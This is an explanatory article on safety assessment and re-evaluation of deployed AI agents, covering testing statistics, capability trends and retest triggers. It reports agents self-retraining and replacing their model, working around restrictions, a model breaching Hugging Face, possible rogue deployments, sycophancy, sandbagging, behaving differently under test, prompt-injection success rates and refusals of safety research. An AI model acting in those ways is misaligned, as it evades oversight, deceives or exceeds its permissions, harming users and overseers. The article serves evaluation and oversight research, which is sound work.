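# Re-evaluating AI agents after deployment, and using AI systems to oversee other AI systems

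## What a safety assessment of an AI agent establishes

An AI agent is an AI model that pursues a task over many steps by using tools, for example to run code or browse the web. Companies use agents to write software, answer customers and carry out research. An agent is deployed when the public or the company that built it starts using it for real work. Before deployment, some developers and outside institutes test the agent for dangerous abilities and harmful behaviour. A safety assessment is the judgement they draw from those tests, and it applies to one version of the agent under one set of conditions. Models, tools and tasks change after deployment, so developers may test the agent again, which is called re-evaluation. They also use other AI models, called monitors, to check what agents do.

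### From model to agent

A language model by itself takes in text and produces text. The software around the model, called the scaffold, turns it into an agent by giving it instructions, a memory and a set of tools. When the model writes a request to use a tool, the scaffold carries it out and returns the result as text, and the model continues from there. This loop runs until the model finishes the task or uses up its budget. Many models also reason in writing before they act or answer, and researchers call this text the chain of thought. A transcript is the full record of one run, with the agent's actions, the tool results and any visible reasoning.

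A test of an agent covers both the model and its scaffold, because the scaffold controls what the model can see and do. Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* describes what is tested as "the harness and the model working together", where "harness" means the scaffold. Little public evidence comes from tests of this kind. The 2025 AI Agent Index, a survey of 30 agents, found safety evaluations of the agent itself for only 4 of the 13 agents with frontier levels of autonomy. For 25 of the 30, the developers disclosed no internal safety results. Leon Staufer, the survey's lead author, says in the University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds* that many developers concentrate on the underlying language model, although behaviour critical to safety also comes from the agent's planning, tools and memory.

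### Capability and propensity

An evaluation is a test of what a system can do (its capability) or tends to do (its propensity). An agent may be able to delete a company's backups but never do so unless someone orders it to. Another agent may be careless with files but lack the access or skill to cause serious damage.

Capability evaluations vary considerably in cost and in the strength of the evidence they give. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), a report from an industry body, describes three approaches. Testers can compare a new model's benchmark scores with those of a model they already consider safe. They can check whether the model removes a specific obstacle to serious harm, such as a novice's lack of laboratory skill. Or they can simulate a large part of a threat from end to end, for example by comparing novices' success at a sequence of steps with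 and without the model.

Propensity evaluations have to separate choice from ability. *PropensityBench* (2025) gives the agent simulated tools that stand in for dangerous capabilities, then pressures it to complete a task. Because the tools supply the ability, the experimenters can attribute the agent's actions to choice. Asking a model what it would do is much easier, but *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) argues that the answers don't measure how an agent behaves across real deployments. Propensities also matter for ordinary performance. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) measured four, including risk aversion and the habit of answering beyond one's knowledge, and found that including them predicted task results better than capabilities alone.

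Propensity is harder to determine than capability because it depends on the situation. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) concludes that the less a deployer knows about the conditions of use, the more the evaluation has to rely on capability. If an agent cannot do something even with good tools and every encouragement, its propensity to do it hardly matters.

### One assessment, step by step

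The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, has published a propensity assessment detailed enough to follow. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) looked for one kind of harm, the quiet sabotage of safety research by an agent working as a research assistant inside an AI company.

The assessment tested fixed versions of four systems: Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.1, OpenAI's GPT-5, and a pre-release snapshot of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. Each ran in a scaffold that imitated Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, as the company might run it internally.

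Researchers created the tasks by combining four factors: the goal (such as reducing a model's tendency to preserve itself), the activity (such as writing training data), whether the work would change the tested model or a different one, and whether the agent worked alone or with a user. Every scenario gave the agent opportunities to do the job badly on purpose. In each run, a second AI model, Sonnet 4.5, played the user and invented the results of the agent's tool calls. Sonnet 4.5 could also return to an earlier point and try another approach, so one run could have several branches.

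An AI grader scored the transcripts using notes on what good work and sabotage would look like in each scenario, and flagged a small share of them. The researchers reviewed the flagged transcripts by hand and judged them all false positives, mostly cases in which the agent had a reasonable justification for a poor but harmless choice. They confirmed no sabotage by any of the four models. However, Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 frequently refused the research outright, and a refused task gives little evidence about how the agent would have carried it out. Souly and colleagues describe the result for Opus 4.5 as "initial evidence against" a propensity to sabotage, and add that a model might sabotage research only when highly confident of escaping notice.

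The developer decides what a score means for deployment. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (El Filali and Bedar, 2026) distinguishes risk assessment, which sets out the harms an organisation will not accept, from evaluation, which measures whether failures occur and how often. Thresholds connect the two. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two configurations of one model, gives an example for biological weapons. Anthropic had set 0.80 as a notable score on two long virology tasks, and the model reached 0.81 and 0.87. From these and other results, including exercises with experts, the company judged that the model could meaningfully help someone with basic training to make a known weapon, but could not replace the rare specialists needed for a new one. It released Fable 5.1 to the public with filters on high-risk biology and cybersecurity, and restricted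 the more permissive Mythos 5.1 to vetted users. Conditional deployment of this kind is more typical than a plain yes or no, since several developers' frameworks tie particular capabilities to particular safeguards.

### What carries the result over to real use

A test result shows how an AI agent behaved in the test. Applying it to deployment requires assuming that the deployed system is the one tested, that the test conditions resemble use, that the test revealed what the system can do, and that there were enough runs to see rare behaviour. Careful statistics do not remove the need for such assumptions. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) derives bounds on the chance that an agent completes a dangerous multi-step task, but warns that they hold only under modelling and transfer assumptions that audits do not test.

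Establishing that the deployed system is the tested one takes more than comparing version numbers, because an agent's score can also depend on its scaffold and on the budget of steps or text it gets. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) notes that a token limit in the tested configuration can cast doubt on how far the score carries over. The safeguards around a model can also change the result. In one set of tests, Anthropic attacked its coding agents with prompt injection, meaning instructions that an attacker hides in material the agent reads. Without dedicated defences, 56.87% of attempts against Fable 5.1 succeeded, but a safety filter had passed about 64% of requests to an older fallback model, Claude Opus 4.8. Every successful attack went through that fallback model, and none of the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 itself answered were affected. Testing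 Fable 5.1 alone would therefore have given a very different picture of the system that users get.

Whether a test resembles real use is harder to establish, and it matters more than the number of tests. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, gives the logical reason. If an agent fails only in situations that are common in use but almost never appear in the test, it can pass any number of test runs and still fail close to 100% of the time in deployment. Kaur also compared two well-known sets of harmful test prompts with 9,089 real user queries. On one measure of textual similarity, the test prompts scored 0.18 against each other and only 0.057 against the real queries. This comparison covers ordinary use. The test prompts may be closer to what real attackers write, but there is no large public collection of such attacks to check them against.

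An agent's simulated environment also has to be convincing, because a model that recognises a test may behave differently in it. Souly and colleagues found that models could barely tell simulated transcripts of ordinary coding tasks from real ones. The best model was 62% accurate, where guessing would give 50%. The models spotted the sabotage scenarios more easily, largely because the stakes were unusually high.

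A safety assessment assumes that its tests succeeded at elicitation, meaning that they drew out what the system can do. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) uses the old distinction between competence (having an ability) and performance (successfully showing it). A low score can mean that the agent lacks the ability, but it can also come from a poor scaffold, a refusal, or deliberate underperformance (sandbagging). To limit the effect of refusals, Anthropic ran several of its biology tests on an earlier "helpful-only" version of the model without the usual safeguards, though even that version occasionally refused. Kaur recommends a positive control, which is a reference model known to have the ability. If the test procedure fails to bring out the ability in the reference model, a similar failure with the new model is very weak evidence that the new model lacks it.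 According to Kaur, laboratories routinely build such reference models but almost never report how often the procedure succeeds on them.

### How much a clean record can exclude

The last assumption, about the number of runs, is the only one of the four that simple arithmetic can settle. Suppose an agent fails in a proportion *p* of runs, and that the runs are independent. The chance of seeing no failure in *n* runs is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the largest failure rate that a clean record leaves open at 95% confidence, set this chance to 5%:

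(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 1,000 runs without a failure, the upper bound is about 0.3%, which would mean about 3,000 failures in a million runs.

| Clean runs | 95% upper bound on failure rate | Failures per million runs at that bound | Chance of missing a 1-in-10,000 failure |
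|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 10 | 25.9% | 259,000 | 99.9% |
| 100 | 2.95% | 29,500 | 99.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.30% | 3,000 | 90.5% |
| 10,000 | 0.030% | 300 | 36.8% |
| 100,000 | 0.0030% | 30 | below 0.01% |

The true failure rate may be far below the upper bound, or even zero. *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* (2026) gives the example of ten runs without a failure. The upper bound is then 25.9%, but someone who began by considering every failure rate equally likely would put the chance of failure on the eleventh run at one in twelve, or about 8.3%.

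The last column of the table matters most for catastrophic behaviour, because even rare failures are unacceptable. A behaviour that occurs once in 10,000 runs would produce about 100 failures in a million runs, but a test of 1,000 runs would miss it nine times out of ten. Kaur calculates that testers need about 30,000 runs to bring the chance of missing it below 5%.

A small test can still give strong evidence about common failures, though it gives little about rare ones. Kaur considers how much a test with no failures should help someone decide between two possible failure rates, one double the other. If the rates are 1% and 0.5%, 520 trials without a failure are about 14 times as likely under the lower rate, which is strong evidence for it. If the rates are 0.1% and 0.05%, the same result is only about 1.3 times as likely under the lower rate, which hardly helps to decide.

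The runs must also be independent, which is hard to achieve. Test designers often write many variations on a few templates, and an agent that handles one variation will tend to handle the others. The usual correction divides the number of runs by 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ, where *m* is the size of each family of similar tests and ρ is the correlation within it. With families of 25 and a correlation of only 0.1, the divisor is 3.4. A thousand runs then provide roughly as much information as 294 independent ones, and the upper bound rises from 0.3% to about 1%. Kaur counts a hundred probes as one trial when an expert chooses each in light of the last reply. The same caution applies to the branches of a single simulated conversation.

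Human approval can also distort the count. If a person reviewed each action and blocked the bad ones, a clean record is partly the reviewer's work. *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* notes that the bound then applies to the failure rate with a reviewer, but an operator who wants to remove the reviewer needs to know the rate without one.

More testing before release is not a realistic way to assess some behaviours. Anthropic concedes in its system card that certain behaviours are too rare for any feasible number of investigations to characterise well. Yet its automated monitoring of internal traffic found Fable 5.1 working around restrictions to finish a user's task, in fewer than 0.01% of the outputs it checked. At that rate, a random sample of 1,000 outputs would have at least a 90% chance of containing no such case.

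Anyone who relies on a safety assessment after deployment needs to know how to keep its result current as the agent and its uses change. They also need to know whether AI systems can do some of the monitoring, because agents produce far more transcripts than people can read.

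## Why an assessment goes out of date

A safety assessment relies on assumptions to apply to real use, and those assumptions can stop being true after release. A developer might retrain the model, a customer might connect it to a new database, an engineer might change how requests reach the servers, or other companies might release agents that the tested agent has to interact with. Some of these changes happen without an announcement or a new version number and leave the product's name and appearance unchanged.

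### An update under the same name

In April 2025 OpenAI updated the GPT-4o model in ChatGPT, then withdrew the update within days because it was sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. ChatGPT was mainly a chatbot, but developers update the models inside agents in much the same way.

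OpenAI had already made five major updates to GPT-4o since its launch in May 2024. Each used another round of reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers, a set of reward signals scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The April update combined several changes, including a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI's early explanation was that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI also said that user ratings sometimes favour agreeable answers.

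The update generally did well in OpenAI's standard evaluations, and the small group of users who tried it in a comparison test liked it. Some expert testers said that the model "felt" slightly off, but the release process had no evaluation for sycophancy that could have confirmed their impression. OpenAI completed the rollout on Friday 25 April, and by Sunday the problem was clear. Engineers changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. At the time, 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

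Repeating the old tests would not have helped here, because OpenAI evaluated the new version and found no problems. An update can introduce a behaviour that nobody had a reason to test for in earlier versions, sometimes through a combination of changes that developers have only examined separately. OpenAI has since concluded that no launch is "small" and has added sycophancy tests to its release process.

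### More ability from the same model

An agent can become more capable while its model stays the same, because its developer can give it new tools, a longer memory, a better scaffold or more computing time. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, reviewed early techniques of this kind and estimated how much a developer would have had to increase training compute to get the same improvement. For most techniques the increase was more than fivefold, and for some it was more than twentyfold. Some techniques involved a little extra training, but this typically cost under 1% of the original training run.

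Later models still gain from extra computing time. When Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, it reported that the model solved 77.2% of SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems, in the ordinary setting. The model solved 82.0% when the software around it generated several attempts at each problem, discarded those that broke existing tests and used a scoring model to choose among the rest. This reduced the share of unsolved problems by about a fifth without changing the model.

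Scaffolds also keep improving after testers have finished. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* notes that increasingly sophisticated scaffolds, including Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, get more capability out of models. A finding that an agent "cannot" do something can therefore go out of date when someone else builds a better scaffold. If the public can build on the model, that person may have no contact with the original assessor. Evidence about propensity can also go out of date, since new tools give the agent opportunities it never had in the tests.

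### Faults between the model and its users

Users reach a model through serving software, which sends each request to a machine, runs the model there and picks each piece of text from the probabilities the model computes. This software changes often, usually without notice to users, because it is not supposed to affect the answers.

In August and early September 2025, three faults in Anthropic's serving software made Claude's answers worse. Anthropic described them that September in *A postmortem of three recent issues*. The first fault sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers configured for much longer inputs. It affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests at first, but a routine change to how the company balanced traffic raised that to 16% in the worst hour. About 30% of the people using Claude Code in that period had at least one message go to the wrong kind of server. The second fault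 occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions. The third interfered with the step that selects the most probable next words.

Anthropic's evaluations missed the decline that users were reporting, partly because Claude often recovers well from isolated mistakes. A test that scores only the final result can miss an error that the model later corrects. The faults also produced different symptoms on different kinds of hardware, which made the reports look inconsistent. And because follow-up messages tended to go to the same server as the first, some users had one bad answer after another while others noticed nothing, a pattern hidden by an average over all users.

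These faults reduced quality, and Anthropic did not report that they made Claude dangerous. They matter for safety assessments because they occurred without any change to the model's weights, the learned numbers that help determine its behaviour. Comparing the deployed weights with the tested ones would therefore not have revealed the faults.

### Learning during deployment

In each case so far, a person changed the system, but an agent that learned from its users would change through ordinary use. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) explains the problem with an imaginary coding assistant called CodeBot.

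Developers usually train CodeBot, freeze its weights, evaluate it and deploy it. It then learns nothing from its users until the developers train, evaluate and release a second version. Under continual learning, CodeBot's weights change whenever users accept, reject or correct its suggestions. After six months, the weights differ from those the evaluators tested, and there has been no new release to prompt another evaluation.

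The essay describes how this could invalidate particular findings. CodeBot might learn about attack techniques from security researchers who discuss them for legitimate reasons, which would make its capability evaluation out of date. It might also learn to refuse less. If users often object to refusals, and most of those who object have a good reason for their request, a system that learns from user satisfaction will gradually comply more readily, even if nobody attacks it. CodeBot might also learn to recognise the style of an evaluation and behave more cautiously during one. Safety training is especially vulnerable because it is stored in the same weights as everything else, and neural networks tend to overwrite old knowledge as they learn.

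Many agents already have a memory of stored notes or documents, and their operators can delete any harmful ones. Continual learning instead changes the model's weights, and nobody knows how to reliably remove a harmful pattern from those. Stored notes can still make an assessment out of date, because an agent that has collected months of notes is using material that did not exist when testers assessed it.

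Testing more often would only partly solve the problem, since a system that learns from all its interactions would also learn from its evaluations. The essay suggests looking inside the model after each batch of updates to check whether the mechanisms behind its refusals are still there, but says researchers have no mature methods for following such mechanisms while a model learns.

CodeBot shows what could happen, but the essay gives no measurements of how fast a real system would change. In January 2026 its author wrote that continual learning had not arrived at scale for frontier models and was probably still far off. But an agent can also change a model's weights by running an ordinary training job. In September 2026 the AI security company Irregular reported such a case in *Agentic Self-Modification in Open-Weights Systems*. In controlled experiments, a coding agent with a routine maintenance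 task retrained and replaced the model behind the application it was maintaining, without being told to. The same model also powered future copies of the agent. Irregular found that this kind of training could remove a model's learned refusals. The agent needed access to the weights, training tools and a way to install the retrained model. Most customers of a commercial model have none of these, but a company that runs an open-weights model, which anyone can download and retrain, may have all three.

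### Changes around the agent

An assessment can also go out of date when the agent stays the same but the conditions it was tested under change. For example, an agent that books hotel rooms through an online marketplace might be tested when people write the listings, set the prices and make most of the competing bookings. A year later, the marketplace might be full of rival agents that reserve rooms within seconds and release them again, while hotels use their own agents to adjust prices and write descriptions for other agents to read. The booking agent could then overpay, get caught in a cycle of booking and cancelling, or follow an instruction that someone has placed in a listing.

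The owner has limited ways to deal with this. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* sorts deployments by how much governance the interacting agents share. One organisation may control every agent, several organisations may operate under agreed rules, or agents may meet on the open internet with no central authority. An organisation that controls every agent can retest the whole system whenever it changes a part. On the open internet, an organisation has no control over the other agents and may not even know that they have changed.

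An assessment can also go out of date when an agent gets new users. A company might test an agent with its own engineers, who notice a faulty command before they approve it, and then offer the agent to staff who approve everything. Wider use matters too, because a failure too rare to show up in a small trial can happen regularly once many more people use the agent.

Wider permissions add opportunities for failure, and they can also remove the reason an assessor judged the agent safe. Suppose an assessor approved an agent because it could read a company's files but not change them, and so never tested whether it was careless with them. In a few seconds, an administrator can let the agent edit and delete those files. Safety then depends on whether the agent is careless, and there may be no evidence about that.

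### How fast capability growth uses up a result

Many assessments conclude that an agent is not yet capable enough to cause a certain harm. How long that conclusion holds depends partly on how quickly agents improve. The most widely used measure of this improvement is the time horizon, developed by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. An agent's time horizon is the time a skilled person takes to do tasks that the agent completes with a 50% success rate.

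METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. For most tasks, METR pays professionals to attempt the work and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs each agent six times on every task and fits a curve to the results. If *t* is the human time, the curve has the form

P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^−(*a* − *b* ln *t*))

where *a* and *b* are numbers fitted for each agent. The chance of success is one half when *a* − *b* ln *t* = 0, so the time horizon is e^(*a*/*b*). The figure describes the difficulty of the tasks and not how long the agent works, since agents are usually several times faster than people on tasks they complete. It is also an average over very uneven abilities. GPT-5 had a time horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had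 mixed results on the rest.

A measure that doubles every *d* months grows by a factor of 2^(*t*/*d*) in *t* months. In January 2026, after enlarging its set of tasks, METR estimated a doubling time of 131 days for models released since 2023 and 89 days for those released since 2024. The doubling time is often quoted as about four months.

| Doubling time | Growth in 3 months | Growth in 6 months | Growth in 12 months |
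|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 131 days | 1.6-fold | 2.6-fold | 6.9-fold |
| 4 months | 1.7-fold | 2.8-fold | 8-fold |
| 89 days | 2.0-fold | 4.1-fold | 17-fold |

The same formula shows how long a safety margin lasts. If a harm requires a time horizon *k* times the one testers measured, the trend reaches that horizon after *d* × log₂ *k* months. A fourfold margin is two doublings, so it lasts eight months when *d* is four.

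This growth comes mostly from new models, so a frozen agent does not improve with it. But developers regularly put newer models into existing products, and the margin then shrinks by the full difference between the old model and the new one. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reports a time horizon of about 5 hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and about 12 hours for Opus 4.6, which was released 2.5 months later. In January she had forecast that the best model would reach 24 hours by the end of the year, but by early March she considered her forecasts for software engineering much too conservative. A frozen agent can also be affected indirectly, because the agents it deals with and the tools available to attackers improve.

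Cotra does not take the 12-hour figure literally. Its 95% confidence interval runs from 5.3 to 66 hours, which is equivalent to more than 14 months of progress at a four-month doubling time. The interval is so wide because the benchmark was nearly saturated, meaning that the best agents completed almost all of its tasks. METR confirmed this in February 2026, even though it had only just enlarged the task set, and in May it added a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. With few difficult tasks left, the results also depend more on how they are analysed. When METR corrected a modelling mistake in March, the time horizons of recent models fell by up to 20%, while those of earlier models changed less.

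When a test is saturated, an agent that has become much more capable can get nearly the same score as its predecessor. Someone who repeats the test could then wrongly conclude that the earlier result still holds.

METR published its latest evidence in November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the update adds far longer and more open-ended tasks, and that some capabilities are still growing exponentially. Progress was weaker on tasks that need judgement. For example, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the results useful.

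Researchers disagree about how useful the trend is for judging a particular deployment. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a reanalysis by the blogger ErnestScribbler (2026), found that the doubling time is much more certain than the time horizons. Allowing for uncertainty in the human times changed the doubling time by less than 10% in every variation. But if METR's human testers were systematically faster or slower than typical professionals, the time horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. An error of that size equals 1.2 doublings, or nearly five months at the four-month rate. The fourfold margin that seemed to last eight months might therefore last only about three months, or as long as thirteen.

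Equal multiples of task length may not be equal steps in difficulty either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed data on 228 tasks and 26 AI models. Among tasks that take humans between 2 and 30 minutes, length hardly affected how difficult the tasks were for the models, but above that range longer tasks were steadily harder. Going from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Quick doublings of the time horizon in the easy range would make a later safety margin look shorter than it is.

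Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared extrapolated time horizons with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At 80% reliability, the extrapolations were 33 times as long as the figure for OpenAI and 41 times as long as Google's. He also found that OpenAI's internal figure grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the extrapolations predicted. Part of the gap is unsurprising, since METR's tasks up to then were self-contained and had clear success criteria, and METR warns that agents do worse on messier work. The comparison is a good reason not to assume that a time horizon describes what an agent can do in an ordinary job.

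Some dangerous abilities resemble benchmark tasks more than ordinary work, which weakens the case for expecting safety results to last. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) says that where progress is easy to check, agents complete software projects that would take experts days or weeks. One of its examples is finding security vulnerabilities. The report also found that agents were significantly weaker at strategic judgement, stealth and anticipating an adversary. An assessment that relies on an agent being poor at finding vulnerabilities will probably go out of date sooner than one that relies on it being a poor strategist.

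The trend may also be speeding up. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises a METR study of AI development at Anthropic. The study found that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and attributed most of the acceleration to AI's contribution to the research. It used a different index of capability, so its figure does not convert directly into a new doubling time. But if the time horizon also grew twice as fast, an eight-month margin would last four months.

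Some assessors now say how soon they expect their conclusions to weaken. For its first Frontier Risk Report, published in May 2026, METR examined the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It concluded that agents inside these companies could plausibly start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It also concluded that the agents could not hide a large one from an active investigation, or keep it running against a determined effort to shut it down. METR expected more robust rogue deployments to become substantially more plausible "in the coming months".

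### When a result can last

Not every assessment goes out of date quickly. Suppose a company runs an agent that sorts scanned invoices into twelve categories. It keeps fixed versions of an open-weights model and the serving software on its own servers. The agent has no internet access and can only assign categories, and the invoices come from the same suppliers each month. New models elsewhere do not make this agent more capable, and it encounters no rival agents. Its original assessment could remain valid for years.

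The evidence that such an agent is reliable can get stronger with time. If the company checks 30,000 ordinary runs and finds no failures, the upper bound on the failure rate falls to about 0.01%, compared with about 0.3% after a test of 1,000 runs with no failures. Because the ordinary runs come from real use, the company also doesn't have to assume that a test resembles real use. The calculation fails if nobody checks the results, or if the invoices change halfway through.

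It is hard to know whether conditions have stayed stable. *The AI Evaluability Gap* (Srivastava and Sah, 2026) includes "temporal validity" among the properties that evidence about an AI system needs, and describes two hospitals that use the same diagnostic model. Both report 94% accuracy. One hospital introduced the model through a randomised rollout, records each case in which a doctor overrides it, and monitors whether the model's stated confidence still matches its results. The other let doctors use it as they liked and has only the accuracy figure. The model may be equally reliable in both places, but if the patients or the equipment change, only the first hospital is likely to find out.

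## When to test again: schedules, triggers and legal duties

A developer can decide in advance when to test a deployed agent again, either by fixing dates or by choosing triggers, which are changes or events that call for a new evaluation. The usual triggers are a change to the system, a sign that a model is nearing a dangerous capability, and an incident. Developers combine these methods because each one misses cases that another can catch.

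### What each kind of timing misses

Tests on a fixed schedule can catch a serving fault or an unannounced update even if nobody has noticed a problem. But they give no warning of problems that arise between tests. The sycophantic version of GPT-4o was in ChatGPT for only a few days, so a quarterly test would probably have missed it.

Writing up and checking the results adds more delay. Anthropic's report on the risks from its models, published on 14 August 2026, covered events only up to 15 July (Mowshowitz, *Anthropic Risk Report*, 2026). METR then examined the section on AI systems automating AI research and published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) on 5 November. METR agreed that the July models posed a low catastrophic risk, and also found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. These findings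 came 16 weeks after 15 July, nearly long enough for the time horizon to double at the four-month rate.

Testing after a change puts the effort where old results are most likely to be out of date. Developers adjust instructions, tools and filters too often to run a full assessment each time, so they usually retest only after "material" changes. But ten small updates might each fall below that bar and still add up to a large difference. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) sensibly deals with this by having the company compare a new version with the last one that was fully assessed, which may be several versions back. These triggers don't catch changes the developer did not make, such as a customer's new tools or the arrival of rival agents.

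A capability trigger concentrates effort on the models that could do the most damage. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI determined that Astra, a model it had not yet released, might have reached the "Critical" level for cybersecurity. A model at this level can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them, without a person guiding each step. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company then extended its monitoring to all use of Astra with tools. After further evaluations, OpenAI confirmed the level in *Path to Astra* on 1 September.

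Such a trigger works only if the developer estimates the capability correctly. In July, another unreleased OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during testing. OpenAI was not monitoring the model, and its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, explained that the company had underestimated what the model could do (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). Capability triggers also do not prompt a retest when a model becomes more careless or deceptive without becoming more capable.

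Incidents show developers what their tests missed. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes limited internal use of a model trained for very long tasks. The model failed in new ways that the existing pre-deployment evaluations had not caught. OpenAI paused access and built new evaluations from the failures. The drawback is that a failure has to happen, and somebody has to notice it, before it can prompt a new test. A security blogger's reading of the August report, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), describes an eleven-month gap in the company's classifiers, the filters that screen for dangerous content. Anthropic had not noticed the gap earlier, so for much of that time there was no known incident to prompt a new test.

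### Safety margins

A test has to give warning early enough for someone to act, so developers set an alert level below the level of capability they consider dangerous. The gap between the two levels, called the safety margin, should be wide enough that a capability cannot cross it between two tests.

How wide depends on the pace of progress and on how quickly the developer responds. Suppose a capability becomes dangerous at level *D*, and the capability of the developer's newest model doubles every *d* months. The developer tests every *T* months and then needs *R* months to complete the assessment and put safeguards in place. In the worst case, a model scores just below the alert level *A*. The developer does nothing until the next test, *T* months later, and its safeguards arrive *R* months after that. The capability has by then grown by a factor of 2^((*T* + *R*)/*d*), so the alert level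 has to satisfy

*A* ≤ *D* / 2^((*T* + *R*)/*d*)

The table gives the smallest safe margin, *D*/*A*, for a developer that needs two months to respond.

| Months between tests | Margin if capability doubles every 4 months | Margin if it doubles every 2 months |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 1.7-fold | 2.8-fold |
| 3 | 2.4-fold | 5.7-fold |
| 6 | 4-fold | 16-fold |
| 12 | 11-fold | 128-fold |

If agents became dangerous at a time horizon of 40 hours, a developer that tests every six months would have to act at 10 hours, or at 2.5 hours if progress were twice as fast. These numbers are only an illustration, because developers mostly define dangerous capabilities by what a model could do or help someone do, rather than by time horizon. But the formula shows that responding a month faster helps as much as shortening the interval between tests by a month.

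Real margins need to be wider than this. Capability jumps with each new model, and a jump can be much larger than the trend predicts. METR's central estimate rose 2.4-fold in the 2.5 months between Claude Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, while a four-month doubling time predicts about 1.5-fold. Measurements can also be too low. The upper end of METR's interval for Opus 4.6 was about 5.5 times its central estimate, and guarding against an error of that size would require widening the fourfold margin to 22-fold.

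Anthropic's experience suggests that a margin is hard to establish in practice. Its first safety policy called for a "6x scaling buffer", a margin measured by the scale of training. In its public record of changes to the policy, Anthropic (2026) acknowledges that the evaluations in one domain were not designed to establish this buffer. It explained in October 2024 that it could not confidently predict a buffer with its techniques and had relied on observation and rough estimates instead.

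Google DeepMind uses "alert thresholds" meant to flag that a model may reach a critical level before the next full assessment. If progress speeds up, the company may lower the thresholds or test more often. It may also revise a threshold that a model has just reached if it judges that the risk is acceptable and the critical level is still distant. This is reasonable when the original threshold was too cautious, but a company that wants to release the model has an incentive to reach that judgement.

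OpenAI reports in its *Frontier Governance Framework* that it has sometimes treated a model as having crossed a threshold because it could not rule this out. It also treats the results of a single round of capability testing as a lower bound on what the model can do.

### What three developers have committed to

Anthropic has lengthened its interval and changed what it applies to. The first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, effective 19 September 2023, called for evaluations every three months. The 15 October 2024 version extended this to six months. Version 3.0, a complete rewrite dated 24 February 2026, introduced Risk Reports covering the company's models together. Anthropic has committed to publishing one every 3 to 6 months, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. The reports cover every publicly deployed model, but include internal models only when Anthropic determines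 that they pose significant risks beyond those of its public ones. Version 3.3, dated 26 May 2026, refines how the company issues updates on individual models between reports.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* includes the aim of having credible outside parties review the reports. Since 29 April 2026 the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps to oversee it, has had the authority to request such a review. Mowshowitz notes that the trust had not done so for the August report. METR has reviewed parts of both reports, with varying access:

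- **February report:** in METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), the reviewers concluded that Anthropic had not adequately supported its claim of very low risk from automated research.
- **August report, on misalignment:** Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked from the internal version of the report alone. Anthropic could veto publication, though it made no redactions.
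- **August report, on automated research:** METR also received extensive non-public data for the review it published in November.

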